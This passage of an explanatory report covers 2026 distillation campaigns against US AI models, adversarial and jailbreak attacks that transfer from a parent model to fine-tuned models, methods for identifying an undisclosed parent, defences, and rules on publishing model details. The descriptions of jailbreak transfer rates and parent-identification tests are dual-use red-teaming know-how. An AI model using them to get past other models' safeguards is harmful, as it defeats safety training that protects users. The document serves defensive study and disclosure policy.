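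The top scores also carry information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used the top 20 to predict facts about an input that the query hadn't asked about, and did better than chance with as few as 100 training examples. This could matter to a company that keeps its inputs private but shares or stores the scores.

### Distillation needs only the answers

A provider can stop returning log-probabilities and lose only the customers who need them, but it has to return answers because they are what it sells. Those answers can be used for distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions or tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without any of its weights, and its architecture can be quite different. AI companies routinely distil their own models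 to make cheaper versions.

Pearce and Landers copied Proofpoint's filter in much the same way, but a student model learns far more from a written answer than from a score. A worked solution to a programming problem, for instance, shows every step.

The datasets can be small. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse one expensive query many times.

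Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

The most detailed public account by an AI company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

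Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check the logs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies competition between the US and China, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract American models' capabilities. The White House made its own accusation that month, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

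In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers about a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a phrase that does not claim the government directed them.

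| Company | Alleged period | US models allegedly used | Alleged gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Training data for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service skills for its models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and coding skills for M2 |
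| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Billions of tokens of output |

Some of the details are puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the first version of R1 came out. Later updates of V3 may account for some of this. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems don't undermine the general claim, which fits what Anthropic had reported, but they are a reason to treat the lists with caution.

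None of the six companies responded to requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that the accusations had no legal basis, that companies everywhere use distillation, and that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It also accused the US of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

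The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the fake accounts, the disguised traffic and the violations of terms of use. The commerce ministry's statement doesn't address the accounts or the traffic. Chinese officials had responded more directly to the US objections at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

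### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

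The published numbers can't settle this. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are tiny next to the trillions of tokens used in a large model's initial training, but developers use much smaller datasets in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and follow instructions. The Shanghai researchers used only 10,750 examples. The best test would be to compare the same model trained with and without the distilled answers, but only the companies could run it, and they have little reason to publish the outcome.

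Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the developer of the student model still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. So the strongest version of the US claim probably goes too far, although distillation could have saved these companies a good deal of time and money. The agencies rightly note that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data by distillation.

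### Limits, account checks and monitoring

Limits on queries work better against the attack on the last layer than against distillation. Finding the width of a large model took millions of queries with an unusual pattern of settings, while 5,000 answers can make a useful training set. Someone asking 100 questions a day would collect that many in 50 days. Large campaigns can also spread their traffic across accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators average fewer than 26 a day per account. Many office workers would exceed that, so a limit low enough to stop such a campaign would drive away ordinary customers.

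Providers try to stop one customer from opening thousands of accounts by blocking certain countries and checking phone numbers, payment cards and, in some cases, faces. But a grey market has developed to evade these checks, according to Uren, who draws on research by Zilan Qian. Its suppliers sell foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and some recruit people in low-income countries to complete checks in person. "Transfer stations" pass customers' requests to the American provider and hide where they came from.

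Most of this market's customers aren't distilling anything. They include students, professors and programmers, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Transfer stations keep prices low partly by selling records of customers' questions and answers to AI developers. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because the training data comes from people doing real work, and there may be no suspicious prompts.

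Monitoring has had some success against campaigns that write their own prompts. Anthropic looks for large volumes of similar requests aimed at a narrow set of skills, much as the Blacklight defence looks for runs of nearly identical images. Tens of thousands of variations on a prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious, even though one such prompt might look harmless. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But the larger campaign it attributed to Alibaba's operators began only two months after Anthropic described its defences. The defences didn't deter everyone, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

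Spreading requests across several companies' services also makes a campaign harder to detect, so the agencies recommend sharing information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing this by early April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a Fudan University article that cites Bloomberg.

Another defence is to reveal less in each answer. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and these notes make especially good training data. Several providers therefore show users only a summary, or nothing at all. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek responded by asking Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Reconstructed reasoning may differ from the original notes, so hiding the notes probably lowers the quality of the data. Hiding them also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model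 reached its answer.

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, without telling them, so that the stolen data is less useful. The agencies say distillers already test for altered answers. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to know.

Most flagged accounts could easily be false alarms. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers, so more than 90% of those receiving worse answers would be innocent. A provider could reduce the harm by altering answers only when several independent signs point to the same group of accounts. A human review or an open suspension would be slower and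 would alert the distiller, but an innocent customer could appeal.

The US could also penalise the companies directly, as Anthropic has urged. Uren thinks this would deter them more than further technical barriers, but doubts that Washington will risk damaging its relations with China. In mid-June it held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist.

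## Attacks on fine-tuned models whose parent model is known

NCSC's warning about naming a parent model is based on the assumption that an attack prepared on the parent can work on the fine-tuned model, or "child". The 2024 edition extends the warning from fine-tuned models in general to any service known to run on a variant of a particular open language model. Experiments since 2018 broadly support the assumption. But researchers have become good at identifying a model's parent from its answers, so withholding the parent's name protects less than it might seem.

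### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Developers who fine-tune a model don't want to move its weights far from the parent's, because it could lose abilities it got from the parent. One popular method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured how much of a parent model remains in models derived from it, using a score close to 1 for models with shared ancestry and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Versions of GPT-2 scored at least 0.996 after LoRA or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) and 0.980 after a short fine-tuning run. A distilled model, which inherits none of its teacher's weights, scored about 0.002, even though distillation made its answers more like its teacher's.

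A fine-tuned model also processes text much as its parent does. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) fed harmful requests to 20 open models and recorded the numbers that each model computed halfway through its layers. They then checked whether requests that produced similar numbers in one model also did so in another. The patterns for Mistral-7B and five models built on the same base matched closely, with rank correlations of 0.95 or more. Mistral's correlation with three Llama models was only 0.11 to 0.13.

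Two networks can give identical outputs while arranging their internal numbers differently, as two maps of a city can differ in which way is up. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows mathematically that a change to the internal numbers that harms one such network is very unlikely to do the same harm in the other. In its experiments with image classifiers, attacks on the picture transferred between networks, but attacks on internal numbers did not. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's arrangement, so an attacker can study the parent's internal numbers and expect them to mean much the same in the fine-tuned model.

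### The 2018 experiments on image classifiers

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) gave the first extensive demonstration of these attacks in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. They call the parent the "teacher" and the child the "student". The student starts with a copy of the teacher's weights, so this isn't distillation.

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers. To make a child model, a developer copies all of the parent's layers except the last and adds a new last layer for the child's categories. The developer then chooses how many of the copied layers to freeze, or leave unchanged during training. Training needs less data and computing power when more layers are frozen.

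Let T(x) be the numbers that come out of the last frozen layer for a picture x. If only the new last layer was trained, with weights W and constants b, the child's scores are

S(x) = W T(x) + b

Suppose an attacker wants the child to mistake person A for person B. The attacker makes tiny changes to a photograph of A until T's output is almost the same as for a photograph of B. The last layer then receives nearly the same numbers in both cases and gives the same answer, whatever W and b are. The attacker can compute T on the downloaded parent, so they don't need the child's weights, its training data or any practice queries.

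Wang and colleagues tested this on four children, using changes too small for them to see.

| Child's task | Frozen layers | Normal accuracy | Success: a chosen wrong answer | Success: any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | 15 of 16 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | 15 of 16 | 88.3% | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 96.2% | 43.7% | 95.4% |
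| 102 kinds of flower | 0 of 50 | 95.6% | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack worked best when the developer had frozen almost all of the parent's layers. It also depended on matching the right layer. Against the face classifier, success fell to 1.2% when the researchers matched the outputs of layer 10 or earlier. An ordinary attack, which alters a picture until the parent misclassifies it, fooled the fine-tuned models less than 0.3% of the time.

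The flower result suggests that developers should retrain every layer, but this isn't always enough. The researchers followed a tutorial for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, to build a classifier that tells ants from bees. They retrained all its layers, yet the attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time, probably because the short, gentle training had barely moved the weights. (With only two categories, any mistake counts as the chosen wrong answer, which makes this an easier test than the flowers.)

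Many developers don't have enough data to retrain more layers. Training only the last layer of the face classifier on 50 photographs of each person gave 97.7% accuracy. Training two more layers as well reduced accuracy to 19.1%.

### Identifying the parent, and three defences

Wang and colleagues also showed how an attacker could identify an unnamed parent. For each candidate, they made an image for which T(x) is all zeros. If the candidate is the parent, W T(x) is zero and the child's scores are just the constants b, which are nearly equal; otherwise, some scores are much higher than others. The researchers measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1.

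The researchers tested this method on seven child models, each with a different parent. The coefficient was below 0.06 for the right parent and above 0.44 for every wrong one. The method also distinguished between two releases of Google's InceptionV3. It required ten images per candidate parent and worked only when all the layers copied from the parent were frozen, which was then the default in Google's tutorial. The researchers followed that tutorial to build a flower classifier, identified its parent, and then made it misclassify images 96.5% of the time.

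They considered three defences. The simplest was to delete random pixels from each image before classifying it. In face recognition, this cut the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen wrong answer to about 30%, but it also lowered normal accuracy from 98.6% to 91.4%. It was useless for iris recognition, because deleting 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 52%.

Retraining the child so that its internal numbers differed from its parent's worked better. The success rate of chosen-answer attacks on the face classifier fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, while the classifier's accuracy fell only to 95.7%. The iris classifier became slightly more accurate. Retraining also stopped the test from identifying the parent. It took two hours instead of several minutes, a modest amount of time for a face recognition system. However, attackers who needed only a wrong answer of any kind still succeeded more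 than 90% of the time on both tasks. This would help someone trying to avoid being recognised more than someone trying to pass as a particular employee.

The remaining proposal was to fine-tune several models from different parent models and combine their outputs by vote. Wang and colleagues didn't test it, and they noted that other researchers had already fooled a group of models by attacking all of them at once.

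### Transfer between open language models

Most measurements of transfer in language models concern jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) prepared jailbreaks on eight open models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each, without querying those versions first. Their best method succeeded on 63% to 89% of harmful requests, depending on the parent model. Further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models safer, lowered the average success rate for one set of fine-tuned models only from about 75% to 67%. LoRA and quantisation made little difference.

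Methods that ignored the parent did far worse, and none succeeded more than about 25% of the time, except one that happened to use the right parent for some targets. But this comparison exaggerates the value of knowing the parent, because the best method was also better in other ways. The right parent usually gave the best results, but when Tan and colleagues prepared the same attack on a wrong parent, it often still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

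Wertheizer and colleagues found an even smaller advantage for related models with an older attack. They prepared 100 or more prompts on each of 20 models and tried them all on Mistral-7B. Prompts prepared on Mistral-7B succeeded 77% of the time. Their figures average about 36% for prompts from six relatives of Mistral and 34% for prompts from 13 models outside its family. Against Llama-3-8B, no more than 5% of prompts from any model succeeded. How well a developer has trained a model to refuse may therefore matter more than whether the attacker has a close relative of it.

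Within families, attacks still transferred more between more similar models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This figure excludes Hermes-2, a relative of Mistral that resisted most attacks from its closest relatives. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.78.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, using more than 10,000 prompts and all 380 ordered pairs of 20 models. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar ones. A shared parent therefore makes transfer more likely, but jailbreaks can also transfer between models that don't share a parent.

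The fine-tuning data sometimes matters more to an attacker than the parent model. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied prompts that make a model write extremely long answers, which ties up the operator's servers. These prompts transferred poorly within a model family but well between models fine-tuned on the same answers from DeepSeek's R1. A developer who hides the parent but names the fine-tuning dataset might therefore reveal the fact that is more useful to attackers.

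### Identifying a language model's parent

An attacker who doesn't know the parent can try to identify it by prompting the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the model's outputs with those of a candidate parent and of unrelated models. The test works because fine-tuned models often continue a text the same way their parents do.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize data from late in training best. It tests whether a fine-tuned model assigns higher probability to its supposed parent's later training examples than to the earlier ones. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of seeing such a strong pattern by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The tester has to know the order of the parent's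 training data, so the method suits the parent's developer better than an outside attacker.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes what is probably the most practical way for an attacker to test whether a model was fine-tuned from a candidate parent. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the candidate parent gets wrong in an unusual way. Unrelated models often agree on the right answer, so a shared mistake is stronger evidence of ancestry. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated Qwen model matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

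Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to wrongly link 1% of unrelated pairs, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs. Four older methods identified between 7% and 19%, partly because the researchers often used different prompt formats for the parent and the child. When the formats matched, the best older method identified 81.6%.

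In a separate trial, the researchers changed the system prompts, gave some models documents to consult, and varied how the models chose words. The new test still detected 93.5% of related pairs. Preparing the questions took about four and a half minutes per candidate, and checking a model took 38 seconds.

A false match barely hinders an attacker. Someone who tests 100 unrelated candidates at this threshold should expect about one false match, and can prepare an attack on each model that matches. A company accusing a rival of breaching a licence would need much stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not test cases where the provider tries to hide the parent, for example by detecting the questions and changing the answers. They drew the questions from a public collection, which would make them easier to detect.

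### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 and did not disclose the parent model for about a day. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026), a developer soon found evidence that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that the evidence was an internal identifier in a response from Cursor's API.

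Both companies confirmed the connection. Moonshot said in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different claim. According to Particle.news, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi and promised to be clearer in future.

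People identified this parent model without a statistical test. A company that wants to keep its model's parent secret has to check every identifier and error message its servers send, as well as its marketing. The complaints were about attribution, licensing and transparency, and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone used the discovery to attack Composer 2.

Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, uses the same parent, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total computing power. That share doesn't show how far the weights moved, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate trial answers, and a long run can leave most of the parent in place.

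### What silence is worth

The value of silence depends mainly on whether the attacker can query the model. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 75% of the time when the attacker prepares it on the right parent and 55% on a wrong one, which is roughly in line with Tan and colleagues' results. If the attacker has to guess and guesses wrong, silence lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. If the attacker can run a test that finds the parent 88% of the time, the success rate is

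0.88 × 75% + 0.12 × 55% ≈ 73%

and silence has gained the developer only two points. An attacker can also avoid the question by training a surrogate on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues found that this improved transfer even when the answers were all to harmless questions.

Keeping the parent model secret helps more when outsiders can't query the system freely, as with a face recognition gate where a failed attempt brings a guard. Even there, an attacker could prepare an image for each of the few popular parent models and hope that one works.

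Customers have good reasons to ask which parent model a supplier used. The parent's licence may restrict what they can do, and some customers won't accept models from certain countries. If someone finds a backdoor in an open model, customers need to know whether their supplier built on it. NCSC warns that using models without "a transparent creation method" makes contamination of the supply chain more likely. A supplier with known customers can name the parent in a component record shared under contract. For a public chatbot or coding tool, customers probably gain more from knowing the parent's name than the developer gains from hiding it.

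Changing the model is likely to protect it better, but ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably do so. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that fine-tuning often made smaller models easier to fool even as they became more accurate. GPT-2's accuracy at recognising hate speech rose by 3.7% on average, while the success rate of attacks rose by 20.4%.

Training models specifically to resist transferred attacks has worked much better. Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral to process harmful requests differently from a model in another family. The success rate of transferred attacks fell from about 36% to 1.1%, including attacks from models related to Mistral. The training took 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor and made Mistral slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The defense was less reliable against attackers who had the protected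 model's weights, but a company that keeps its model private can usually prevent attackers from getting them.

Tan and colleagues propose secretly reordering and rescaling the parent's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. In their tests on four model families, this cut the attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. The size of the effect is surprising. Since the altered parent responds even to jailbreaks just as the original does, any protection has to come from a difference in how the fine-tuning proceeds. Reordering alone shouldn't cause that, although rescaling might. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before developers rely on this defense.

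A developer knows which parent model it fine-tuned, so it can develop attacks on the parent and try them on the fine-tuned model before launch, whichever defence it chooses.

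## Deciding what to publish: GPT-2 and the disclosure rules that followed

Developers can publish or withhold many things about a model, from small details such as the name of its parent model to its design and weights. In 2019 OpenAI published the design of its language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the largest version. Within about six months, two students had built a similar model from public information. NCSC has since described how to review material before release, and the EU and California have passed laws on what AI developers must disclose and to whom.

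### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February. At the same time, the company released a technical paper, code for generating text, and a small version with 124 million weights, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

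OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. NCSC's advice concerns attacks on an AI system rather than harm done with one. But in both cases, developers have to decide which details to release.

OpenAI called its decision an experiment. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

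In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, MIT Technology Review reported in August. It would publish larger and larger versions of the model, studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August. Four research organisations worked with OpenAI on the larger versions, studying how people respond to the model's text, how to detect that text, how extremists might use the model and how biased it is.

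### How two students rebuilt it

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights. They and their colleagues described the method in *OpenGPT-2*.

The students took the design from OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had also explained that its text came from web pages linked on Reddit, and that it kept only links that earned at least three points from other users. The students gathered links by nearly the same rule from a public archive of Reddit posts, then removed Wikipedia pages, non-English text, near-duplicates and very short documents. OpenAI had already released the program that splits text into tokens, along with the small model.

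They still lacked training code, so they adapted that of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept almost all of its settings. Google donated the computing power, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices.

The students never learned exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data, and their attempts to ask the GPT-2 team failed. Even so, their model predicted the words in most of the standard test texts about as well as OpenAI's did.

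OpenAI said that month that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2. One was a student at the Technical University of Munich who planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The weights stayed out of public reach only while every group that could reproduce them held back. Gokaslan and Cohen released their version, partly because they believed a public model would help people detect machine-written text.

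OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one. The company also conceded that determined people could replicate a language model without its help. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version.

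### What withholding the weights achieved

The delay gave OpenAI about six months before anyone else published a model of the same size. It's hard to say whether this prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but none with the skill or plans to do much of it. They couldn't see what governments or organised criminals were doing. By November, three months after the students' release, OpenAI still had no evidence of misuse. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't yet very useful to spammers, because someone still had to check what it wrote. If so, the delay had little effect, good or bad.

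When a developer publishes the training method, withholding the weights only keeps the model from people who can't pay to train it again, and the price of training falls over time. In May 2024, a free program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Karpathy later reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours on rented machines at $28 an hour, for a total of $672 (3DTested, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). That is about a seventy-fifth of the students' figure, though the two runs used different software and data.

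Withholding a model's weights does more to prevent copying when training is expensive and the method is also secret. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to the same report, and OpenAI published neither its size nor its architecture, so two students could not have rebuilt it in a summer. A competitor could still train a model on GPT-4's answers, as the distillation campaigns of 2026 show, but that would produce only a partial copy.

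A second lesson is that a developer reviewing a paper before publication has to consider what readers could combine it with, including work its competitors publish. OpenAI kept its training code private, but the students used another team's code instead.

Staged release also requires the developer to guard the weights until they are released. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online in 2022 before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the online version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

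### Reviewing an announcement line by line

OpenAI worked out its procedure as it went along. NCSC suggests having one ready. An organisation first decides which kinds of material need a review, then assesses each item on four points:

- whether it resembles information that attackers used in known cases, such as those in MITRE ATLAS;
- whether it exposes a weakness in this particular system;
- how its release would benefit the organisation, the system or the wider community;
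- whether the message is worth the risk.

NCSC also recommends briefing everyone who releases information to the public, because marketing staff can't send a sentence for review if they don't know it's sensitive.

In this invented example, Marlow Systems is about to launch ClaimSight, which reads motor insurance claims and flags suspicious ones. The table shows how the process might work for six statements from the company's draft press release, privacy policy and code release.

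| Draft statement | What a fraudster could do with it | Version to publish |
|---|---|---|
| "ClaimSight flags suspicious claims for a human investigator." | Very little | Unchanged |
| "We fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 200,000 past claims." | Prepare an attack on the same parent model | "We fine-tuned an open model on past claims." |
| "It catches 94% of fraudulent claims over £1,000 and 60% of smaller ones." | Choose the size of claim most likely to pass | "It catches most fraudulent claims." |
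| "Claimants can see their risk score, from 0 to 1,000, in the app." | Resubmit a claim with small changes and watch the score | "Claimants can see whether their claim needs further checks." |
| "We keep photographs for 90 days and retrain our model on them every night." | Send in photographs meant to mislead the model, and test the effect the next day | "We keep photographs for 90 days and use them to train our model." |
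| "Our test code and settings are on GitHub." | Find the cut-off for flagging a claim, or a password left in the settings | Code only, after a scan for passwords |

The score in the fourth row fails the first test because it repeats what happened to Proofpoint. Rewriting the sentence isn't enough, since anyone with the app would still see the number. Marlow has to change the product, and it's much better to find this out before the launch.

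Detection rates can help an attacker even when they are accurate and useful. Suppose the insurer pays every claim that ClaimSight doesn't flag. A false claim for £3,000 has a 6% chance of getting through, so it earns £180 on average. A false claim for £900 has a 40% chance and earns £360. A fraudster who reads the press release would therefore claim the smaller amount, which earns twice as much on average. But insurers need these rates to decide which small claims to check by hand, so Marlow should give them the breakdown under contract.

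Whether to publish the parent model's name is harder to decide. ClaimSight is harder to test than a public chatbot because each attempt requires a policy and a plausible accident, so an outsider would struggle to identify the parent. Marlow loses almost nothing by leaving the name out of the press release, as long as its customers can get it.

Marlow has less choice about what to publish in its privacy policy, because UK data protection law requires it to tell claimants what it uses their photographs for and how long it keeps them. It doesn't have to say how often it retrains the model, and only an attacker is likely to need that detail.

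Someone at Marlow still has to decide each case, and NCSC offers no scale for weighing benefit against risk. Two sensible reviewers could disagree about the second row. But most of these changes affect only a few words, and none misleads the reader.

### What the law requires for each audience

Marlow's solution was to give the details to customers and a plainer version to everyone else. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does something similar for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build into their products. Its rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

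| Audience | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |
| Companies that build the model into their own systems | The model's abilities and limits, its architecture and number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, and the type and origin of its training data |
| The EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request | All of this in more detail, with design choices, training methods, test results, computing power and energy use |

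Regulators must keep what they receive confidential, and developers can protect their trade secrets when meeting their duty to other companies. A developer that releases its model under a free and open licence and publishes the weights and architecture doesn't have to prepare the second and third sets of documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The disclosures in the middle row are in tension with NCSC's advice. Architecture, size and the origin of the training data all help an attacker build a surrogate. A popular model may have thousands of business customers, and a document sent to all of them won't stay secret for long. Contracts can slow its spread, and few of those customers have a reason to attack their own supplier, but a developer should assume that a determined attacker can get a copy.

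Even the public summary can help an attacker a little. Under the template the European Commission published in July 2025, developers list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Copyright holders can use the list to check whether a developer took their work, but someone who wants to poison a future model can also use it to choose which sites to tamper with. The largest sites are easy to guess anyway, so the benefit to copyright holders probably outweighs this risk.

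California took a different approach with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights from theft.

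Companies may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A company could therefore state that it restricts who can copy its weights but black out the names of the systems that enforce this.

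The EU's rules specify in advance who gets which information, while California lets the company decide first what to redact. Readers of the published version can't tell whether a redaction hides a real security risk or something embarrassing. Requiring companies to keep the full text helps, because the state's attorney general then has something to examine in a dispute, but the requirement would be more useful if somebody checked redactions routinely.

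Developers disclose much less than an outsider might expect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall is partly due to new companies and stricter questions, so it overstates how much individual companies changed.

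Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and affect people. Security can explain only some of this secrecy, because figures on how a model affects its users wouldn't obviously help someone trying to fool or copy it. Competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits are more plausible reasons. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM has less to protect because it gives away the weights of many of its models.

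### The accidental release of Claude Code

Review procedures and disclosure laws deal with information a company means to publish, but companies can also publish information by mistake, as Anthropic did on 31 March 2026 with the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool.

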